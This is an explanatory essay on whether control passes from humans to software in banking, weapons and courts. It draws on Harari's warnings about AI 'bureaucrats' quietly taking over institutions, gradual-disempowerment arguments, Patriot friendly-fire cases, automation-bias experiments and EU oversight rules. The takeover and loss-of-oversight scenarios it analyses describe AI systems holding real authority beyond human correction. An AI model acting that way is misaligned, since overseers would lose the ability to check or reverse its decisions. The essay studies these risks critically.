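# Who holds power when algorithms make bank, military and electoral decisions

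## Harari's claim and how to tell who holds power

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions or to produce recommendations that people act on. Banks use it to score loan applicants, armies to identify possible targets, and election offices to compare the voter roll with other databases and list people who may not belong on it. Usually a loan officer, commander or registrar has the final say, and the software is then called a decision-support system. Delegation means letting a person or a system either make a decision outright or produce a recommendation that the person who signs off normally follows.

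The person who signs off on a decision often cannot check it. She may lack the time or the data, or the system may be opaque, meaning that the people who use it or are subject to it cannot find out why it gave a result. If she approves every decision she is given, it is fair to ask who is deciding.

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, argues that power can pass to software while humans keep their titles, and that societies may not notice. He made several versions of this claim between 2020 and 2026, and they do not all assert the same thing.

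### The prime minister, the party and the cows

On 30 June 2020 Harari spoke with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, at an event held by RadicalxChange, a movement that works on new designs for democracy and markets. Barmé (2020) published the transcript in *Viral Alarm*. Harari described a thought experiment in which a prime minister's algorithm predicts a huge financial crisis and prescribes a response, but gives no reasons because no human brain could work through the data behind it. The prime minister is still "the one in charge", Harari said, but "it's the algorithm running the show". He added that "this is increasingly happening", but gave no real examples or other evidence for that claim.

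Harari told a second, more carefully worked-out story in the same conversation. Suppose China's Communist Party lets an algorithm appoint its lower-ranking officials, while people still choose the members of the Politburo. The algorithm follows the party's 80 million members and learns from experience. Soon nobody in the party knows why one official rises and another does not, but the leaders trust the system. If the Politburo later decides that this has gone too far, it is too late, because the algorithm has already filled the ranks below. Harari offered this as a plot for a science fiction novel, though he also thought such a takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion. Unlike the prime minister's story, this one includes a mechanism by which leaders lose power. They first trust the algorithm, then stop understanding its decisions, and finally cannot reverse them.

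In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, Harari put his claim most concisely: "it's the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators, that will be calling the shots". He conceded that the AI of the day was narrow and, outside its field, stupid. He compared it to a brilliant tax lawyer, who is helpless on the savannah but formidable inside the American legal system. Software in a bank or a ministry likewise needs no army, because it can act through the institution's own powers. Harari was more careful about a real case, saying he was not sure which account of Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza to believe.

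Harari's favourite example is finance. On 7 May 2024 he spoke at the Innovation Summit of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and BIS published the recording as *In conversation with Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) reports that he guessed perhaps one per cent of people really understand the financial system, and asked what happens if AI makes it so complicated that nobody does. In December 2024 he told Bruce Edwards, of the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that AI could invent financial devices that no human can understand, let alone regulate.

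Harari introduced a comparison between people and farm animals in an Economist interview in August 2026, which the Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* summarises. He said that human finance controls the lives of cows and chickens, which have no idea that finance exists. "This is likely to be our position in ten years," he said. In October he told Veda 24 that his biggest fear was "collective dementia", a gradual loss of the ability to understand the systems that govern people's lives. In that interview, which Business Today also reported, he called AIs "bureaucratic natives", born in the office as humans were born in the forest, and this time estimated that the change would take "10 or 20 years".

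### Three claims that need separate evidence

Harari moves between tenses, sometimes within one interview. "The AIs are taking over the financial system," he said in October 2026, and a moment later he was describing a system that would control people's lives a decade or two on. The remark about the prime minister is in the present tense. The question to the central bankers was a conditional. Pulled apart, there are three claims here:

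- Control over important decisions has already moved from humans to software.
- It will move within ten or twenty years.
- People will not notice.

Evidence from existing institutions can settle the first claim case by case, by showing whether humans in a given bank, army or election office sign off on decisions that software makes. The second is a forecast, so present cases cannot confirm it, though they can show whether the mechanism works at all. Harari does not treat the outcome as fixed. He told Tang that he rejects technological determinism, and at the BIS he named good institutions as the remedy.

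The third claim is the weakest as he states it, because he has given at least two versions of it. In the cow version, people never perceive the system that rules them, while in the Politburo version they perceive it too late. His August 2026 interview suggests a third version, since he expects people to come to distrust a financial system whose decisions they cannot explain, which they could do only if they had noticed it.

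If only one per cent of people understand finance, as Harari suggests, then most of humanity has long lived under a system it cannot follow, and software had little to do with it. During that time, power lay with people who understood the system or owned enough of it not to need to. In his cow example, too, the cattle do not understand the cattle market, but farmers and traders do, and they gain from it. So a system's opacity shows that somebody has lost control or never had it, but not that a machine has gained it.

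### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Kaczynski

Long before Harari, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine built by humans need not stay open to human interference. His evidence was a draughts program that beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism can then be correct but too late to matter. An operator may therefore have a working switch but not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because no signal comes back from his limbs.

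Wiener also had the political half of the idea. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners, even though the owners had legal authority over them.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, applied the argument to offices and government ministries. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned about systems that organisations had adopted to help people make decisions, but that their users no longer understood and could no longer do without. These systems resemble the bureaucracy that Harari described about half a century later.

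The bleakest version came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had murdered three people with bombs. It reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and admitted he was troubled to find the reasoning hard to dismiss. Kaczynski expected humans to drift into dependence on machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or have machines seize it. Machine decisions would give better results than human ones, and people would rely on them until society was too complex to run without them and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He also described an alternative, which people tend to forget, in which humans might keep control of the machines but only a tiny elite would hold it. AI researchers now discuss the drift under the name of gradual disempowerment.

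These warnings differ from what the AI literature usually calls the control problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, for example, Yampolskiy (2020) deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Wiener's draughts program was not superintelligent, and Harari's bureaucrats need not be either.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior who signs what a subordinate has decided has only formal authority. None of their examples involves computers. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. A country's president controls only a small number of the decisions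 that the executive branch makes. Harari's prime minister is therefore in a position that was ordinary before algorithms, and the remaining question is who or what now has the real authority.

In their model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each project brings the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, and a few are bad enough that neither would pick a project without knowing the payoffs. Both investigate. The agent learns all the payoffs with probability *e* and otherwise learns nothing, while the principal learns them with probability *E*. She has formal authority throughout and can always overrule him.

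If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a choice of her own would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it is rational. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead. The agent has real authority only when he alone knows the payoffs, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

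Suppose an agent is nearly always well informed, with *e* = 0.95, and the principal at first checks nearly everything, with *E* = 0.9. The agent's real authority is then (1 − 0.9) × 0.95 = 0.095. If the principal's workload grows until *E* falls to 0.1, the agent's real authority rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The agent goes from deciding about one case in ten to deciding more than eight in ten, with no change to the rules, job titles or organisation chart.

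Whether this hurts the principal depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the degree to which the two parties want the same thing. They write it as α, a number above 0 and up to 1. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal's expected profit is α*B*, where *B* is her best possible profit. Her overall expected profit, before the cost of her own effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With *B* set at 100, the example gives these results.

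| | *E* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows and chooses | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Only the agent knows, and the principal approves | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Principal's expected profit if α = 0.9 | 98.6 | 87.0 |
| Principal's expected profit if α = 0.2 | 91.9 | 27.1 |

Real authority moves by the same amount in both profit rows. When the agent's interests are close to the principal's, her profit falls by about 12 points, and she may well accept that in exchange for not having to read every file. When their interests are far apart, she loses most of her profit. Showing that control has moved is therefore different from showing that the move did harm, and Harari tends to conflate the two.

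The model also explains why a sensible superior lets this happen. Her gain from a little more checking is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *e* is how often the adviser is informed. With α at 0.9 and *B* at 100, that gain is 55 if the adviser is informed half the time, but only 14.5 if he is informed 95% of the time. She therefore checks a better adviser less. His real authority rises because he is better informed and because she checks him less, without anyone having to seize it.

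Aghion and Tirole describe several other conditions that have the same effect. A superior overloaded with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. When a project is urgent and loses value with every day of delay, she investigates briefly or not at all before she approves it. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the superior can verify once she has it, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. The crisis in Harari's story combines urgency with soft information, and under those conditions a prime minister with an entirely human staff would probably sign too.

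The principal's potential loss from reversing a decision also matters. Sometimes the agent is allowed to start without approval, and the principal can stop him later. She will do so only if she expects to lose more by letting him continue than by stopping him, so she leaves smaller errors uncorrected. The Politburo in Harari's second story would lose so much by stepping in that it leaves every error uncorrected.

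### When the agent is software

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI, and they fit it imperfectly, mainly because of motive. Aghion and Tirole's agent wants perks, a better career or an easier life. A credit-scoring program has no desires, only an objective that somebody chose, so any gap between that objective and the interests of the person who signs results from somebody's choice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) concludes that an AI agent without ambition is a perfect instrument for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and its data. On this view, (1 − *E*)*e* still measures how much power the signatory has lost, but finding out who gained it requires looking at who controls the software.

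The maker of a system often keeps some control over it. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park, a BIS economist writing in a personal capacity, applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to language models that organisations rent from vendors. He distinguishes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model towards certain values, the customer writes the prompts and the workflow, and the employee asks the questions. The customer can adjust everything except the vendor's training. Park calls this stacked delegation, meaning that a firm delegates judgement to a system whose limits another firm has set and can change.

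Park expresses this limit mathematically. Suppose a model recommends option B with probability *p* when asked neutrally, and a customer with good reasons for A rewrites the prompt. Park measures how far the model's behaviour must shift before it favours A, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The required shift is about 0.51 units when *p* is 0.9, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. If the vendor's training allows only a smaller shift, no prompt will make the model favour A.

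Park then tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama on 20 two-way business dilemmas. One Llama version was from before the training that instils the vendor's values, and the other was from after it. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure from the context, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The Llama comparison is solid evidence that the training causes rigidity, but Park can only infer the same cause from the commercial models' rigidity, because vendors do not release versions from before this training. His scenarios are also invented, and his argument does not cover organisations that train their own systems.

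The model also leaves out error. In the model, an agent who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but most scoring software returns a score however poor the data. With such software, the third row of the table represents baseless recommendations approved by an equally ignorant reviewer, instead of inaction. In an office with 10,000 cases, there are 50 of these when the reviewer checks hard and 450 when she hardly checks. A system's reputation can make the problem worse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI may gain informal authority from real or merely perceived competence, and people who rely on a system tend to follow even its wrong advice, which is known as automation bias.

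Aghion and Tirole also assume that the principal knows α, presumably from watching her subordinate over the years. A reviewer who checks one file in ten and cannot see how the software reached its result in the other nine has little chance to learn whether the software's objective matches hers. She may believe that she is in the α = 0.9 row when she is in the α = 0.2 row.

Much of the case for delegation in the 1997 paper is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled stops trying. This problem does not arise with software, which favours the humans who oversee it. A reviewer can reject its output all day without making the next score worse, so the only good reasons not to intervene are to save her own time and keep the process fast.

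### What to ask of each case

If the person who signs a decision no longer controls it, control may lie with the software, the company that made the software, the organisation that owns or runs it, or more senior officials who set the terms. Five questions help to tell these possibilities apart.

The first question comes from congruence and asks who set the goal and who set the threshold. The threshold is the score above or below which a system's output triggers an action, such as a refusal or a letter to a voter. Moving it can change thousands of outcomes in an afternoon without any change to the software. When a bank's risk committee picks the threshold, control passes from the loan officer to the committee, however sophisticated the scoring is.

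Once a goal is set, somebody draws up the options for the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever controls which options appear can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. To tell who holds power, we therefore need to know who produces the list, whether the person in charge can add to it, and whether that person ever sees what it left out.

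The next question is whether that person can find an error and reverse it in time. This test combines *E* with Wiener's clock and the difficulty of going back. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it happens, may satisfy the rules and still fail it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is informative only alongside the error rate and the minutes a reviewer spends on each file. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers never look or that the system is nearly always right. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates who expect a refusal stop proposing, so a low count can even mean that the boss is firmly in control.

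Someone must also be able to switch the system off without doing more harm than the institution can bear. Harari told Gardels that talk of pulling the plug makes sense for one malfunction in one place, but makes no sense once AI runs through every army, hospital and school. One can test this in each institution by asking whether the old procedure still exists, whether anyone remembers how to run it, and who would lose money or lives in the meantime. It also matters who controls the switch, because a vendor that can withdraw or alter a system overnight has a power that its customer lacks. *Relational Norms* warns that AI systems can mask where control resides, since providers may keep more influence than they admit while the human operators take the blame.

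The last question, and the only one that bears on Harari's third claim, is whether anyone noticed the change. When people learned of it matters more than what they thought of it. If officials announced the change, argued about it and wrote rules for it, people noticed, whether or not they liked the result. If it came to light years later, through a lawsuit, a leak or a disaster, that supports his claim.

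## Whether a human reviewer stops a machine's mistakes

Armies, courts and banks that use decision software tend to respond to claims like Harari's by saying that a person is in control because a person approves each decision. This assumes the person will notice and reject a wrong recommendation. Soldiers have supervised automated weapons for decades, sometimes with fatal results, and psychologists have deliberately given volunteers wrong advice to see who follows it.

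### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on it over more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds its fire until an operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the launch goes ahead if the operator hesitates.

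Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle every step. The Army was delighted with Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scuds, although scientists disputed its success. It kept relying on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned where this would lead in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

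Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards its base. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew launched a missile and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

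The crew, not the computer, fired the Patriot. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace to check the computer against. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to the press report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in line with the rules. Much of the authority over the launch lay with the people who had written the criteria and the firing doctrine.

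To give themselves a second look before firing, commanders then kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the screens showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

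Central Command's account differs slightly. According to a December 2004 press report by Thomas E. Ricks, reposted by the AI Incident Database, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. If that is right, three groups reviewed the track and made the same error, so the additional reviewers did not help.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, which moved control again, this time to a more senior headquarters. The units launched nothing more during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers this loss of trust in Patriot even worse than the shootdowns, because it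 effectively took the system out of the war.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also wrongly destroyed two aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the error rate was about one per 20,000 sorties, which makes the system look almost infallible. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, which means 18% of them were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs a figure closer to 18%.

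The Board considered the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. In an earlier briefing, the Army had advised running the systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also acknowledged in the briefing that exercises before the war had shown how unreliable the identification equipment was.

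In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience just having someone at the console was often enough to satisfy it. He still wants to keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

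*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of automated weapons are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, so the military should certify a design before it awards the contract. The Patriot case only partly supports this. The crews could not change the classification criteria or the all-or-nothing automatic mode. But in the middle of the war the Air Force changed who could fire, without touching the software, and the shootdowns stopped, though this also meant giving up the missile defence.

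### Wrong advice on purpose

Investigators looked at these two incidents because they went wrong, so the incidents cannot show how often reviewers catch an error. Researchers can measure this in an experiment where they control when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports one that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In each round they gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and described the adviser either as extensively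 tested or as still in testing.

In the full sample, people were especially likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate their knowledge.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Besides automation bias, they measured algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's correct advice because it comes from a machine. The results below cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

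| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Reported algorithm aversion, share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The headline figures of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets understate how often reviewers adopted the AI's mistakes, because the total includes trials in which its advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, about one in five or six members of the public switched to its answer, as did about one in twelve cadets. Even these rates are probably too low as a measure of reviewers' failures, because they leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

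The aversion figures are harder to trust because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 519 trials with advice, and the analysis contains 516, nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, but these counts do not establish that. The researchers also acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

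The gap between the cadets and the public is better established, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The cadets also switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. West Point's training may explain these differences, but the experiment did not vary training, and the two surveys were separated by three years of public exposure to AI.

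The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took a little extra work, and those who thought well of AI were worse at spotting them. This happened even without the pressure of a military attack or a threat to life.

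Many American courts give judges risk scores, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw the score in 1,891 cases, and seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges override the scores often, so very little control has passed to the software in these courts.

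There is little evidence on when judges improve decisions by overriding a risk score. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial scores had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A judge has good reason to doubt a tool that gets this comparison wrong about three times in ten, and she may know something the tool does not, such as whether the defendant showed remorse. But tiredness or a defendant's manner can also sway her.

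### Why some reviewers obey and others do not

Time is the most obvious difference. The Patriot crew had a minute and the volunteers had seconds, and how long officers took to review targets in Gaza is still in dispute. But extra time helps only a reviewer who has other information to check the machine's output against. The Patriot crew might well have identified the Tornado within their minute if their link to headquarters had been working. Since it wasn't, a longer wait would have helped mainly because the computer would probably have corrected its own error. A judge has the case file and can see the defendant, so she can form her own view without the score.

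Hawley observes that automation often gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and sustained watching is tiring. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening, and they are out of practice at doing the job by hand.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes several experiments suggesting that an explanation from the software does not necessarily make its recommendations easier to check. An explanation that gives the reviewer nothing to check only makes the system more persuasive. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later studies found that examples people could reason from helped, as did sources they could look up and inconsistencies they could notice.

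Reviewers also learn from the errors they see. Patriot crews had trained on generic threats and had little practice in recognising false alarms. Desert Storm had produced anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, which left the Army overconfident. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior likewise checks a better adviser less. A judge who jails someone the score rated safe, by contrast, never finds out what he would have done if released, so she cannot learn from experience whether her overrides are any good.

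A reviewer's decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a Patriot crew thinks there is a probability *p* that the track is a missile aimed at them. Let *L* be the harm from holding fire if the missile is real, and *F* the harm from firing if it is not. They do better to fire whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If they weigh their own lives four times as heavily as the risk to an unknown aircraft, they should fire at any *p* above 20%, so they may follow the machine even when they think the track is probably harmless.

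Blame can also affect whether a reviewer overrides a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people condemn harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. When a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, accepting it feels like doing nothing, while overriding it is an act attributed to the reviewer. A judge has to make an order whether or not she follows an algorithm's score, so the score protects her less from blame.

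Pressure can also lead reviewers to overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and misidentified the plane. Following the system would have saved the passengers, so an institution that teaches its reviewers only to distrust machines will make such errors more likely.

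### Green's critique and Europe's rule

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument starts from the finding that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad recommendations, and when they override the algorithm, they often do so wrongly or unfairly. He argues that the rules nevertheless make the software look safe, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the system causes harm, the reviewer is blamed instead of the vendor and the officials who chose the system. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that the planned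 form of oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review and democratic approval.

The Patriot case fits the argument about blame well, because a board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had acted within a badly designed arrangement. The claim about human ability holds in some settings more than others, since the cadets did not switch in the great majority of trials with wrong advice. The claim about legitimacy, that agencies adopt bad systems because an oversight rule protects them from criticism, is harder to test, and no experiment has compared agencies with and without such a rule.

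Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known rule of this kind, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

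These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have covered Patriot.

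Article 14 addresses part of Green's complaint, because it puts duties on the maker as well as the reviewer and treats overreliance as a known hazard. But it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A provider can supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without anyone measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. Two-person verification helps most when the second person's errors are independent of the first's, and the F/A-18 case shows that several reviewers can make the same error.

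One reply that defenders of human review make to Green is that reviewers should commit to a judgement before they see the machine's, so that they have something to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make people verify the output independently. But every participant in the aircraft experiment gave an answer first, and 18% of the public still switched when the AI was wrong. The practice also takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

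A second response is to train reviewers on known errors. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this, but wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. The Army had not lengthened the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that in aviation, a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

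### How to read an override rate

The remaining reply is to audit the override rate, which is how often reviewers disagree with the machine. An auditor can collect this rate easily, but it means little on its own. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that she rejects. The override rate is then *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*. The table shows four invented offices with 10,000 cases each, in which rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

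| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 20 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 900 |
| Poor system, attentive reviewer | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Fair system, erratic reviewer | 500 | 200 | 1,800 | 20% | 2,100 |

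The first two offices have the same override rate, but the second makes 45 times as many wrong decisions. Setting a target for overrides would not help, because a reviewer can meet it by overriding decisions at random. In the last office, the reviewer overrides constantly and ends up with far more errors than the 500 she would have had by approving everything. The high override rates in American courts could match either of the bottom two rows.

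To tell these offices apart, an auditor needs cases with known answers. She can slip 100 wrong recommendations into the reviewer's ordinary queue, stop them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewer rejects. The attentive reviewer in the first office would reject about 90 and the inattentive one in the second about 10. A similar batch of correct recommendations would identify the erratic reviewer. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what those are.

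Lumbroso proposes that whoever makes a consequential choice should record what would have changed it, so that someone else can test the claim. He points to a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways among defendants with identical risk scores. The state counted how often judges complied but did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern emerged only when economists later analysed the cases together. His own examples come from software projects he worked on, and he offers them as illustrations rather than proof. A Patriot crew could not write such a record in its one minute, but the officials who set the classification criteria had years to write one.

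## Credit scores and who refuses the loan

Much of what the Patriot crews did in 2003 followed from criteria that other people had written years earlier. Consumer lending is similar, except that the criteria often come from two companies. One builds the credit score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. The other, the lender, sets the score below which it refuses a loan.

### From application to refusal

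Suppose Anna asks a bank for €10,000. The bank takes the facts on her form and buys a record of her debts and payments from a credit agency, a company that collects such records from many lenders. A statistical model built on data about past borrowers then estimates the probability that she will default, on the assumption that she will behave as people with similar characteristics have.

A standard method is logistic regression, in which each fact about the applicant adds to or subtracts from a total *z*, and the estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Say everyone starts at −4.1, a missed payment in the past year adds 0.7, and less than a year in the current job adds 0.45. Anna has a missed payment and a new job, so her *z* is −2.95 and her estimated probability of default is 5%.

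The bank's risk committee still has to decide whether a 5% chance of default is too high. If Anna repays, the bank earns €600, and if she defaults, it loses €9,400 on average. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit is 600(1 − *p*) − 9,400*p*, or 600 − 10,000*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 6%. The committee therefore sets the threshold at 6%, and Anna gets her loan.

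Now suppose the bank's own borrowing costs rise by €200 per loan. A repaid loan then earns only €400 and a default costs €9,600, so the break-even point falls to 4%, and the committee moves the threshold to match.

| Estimated probability of default | Applicants | Threshold at 6% | Threshold at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | Approve | Approve |
| 3% | 3,000 | Approve | Approve |
| 5% | 2,000 | Approve | Refuse |
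| 8% | 1,200 | Refuse | Refuse |
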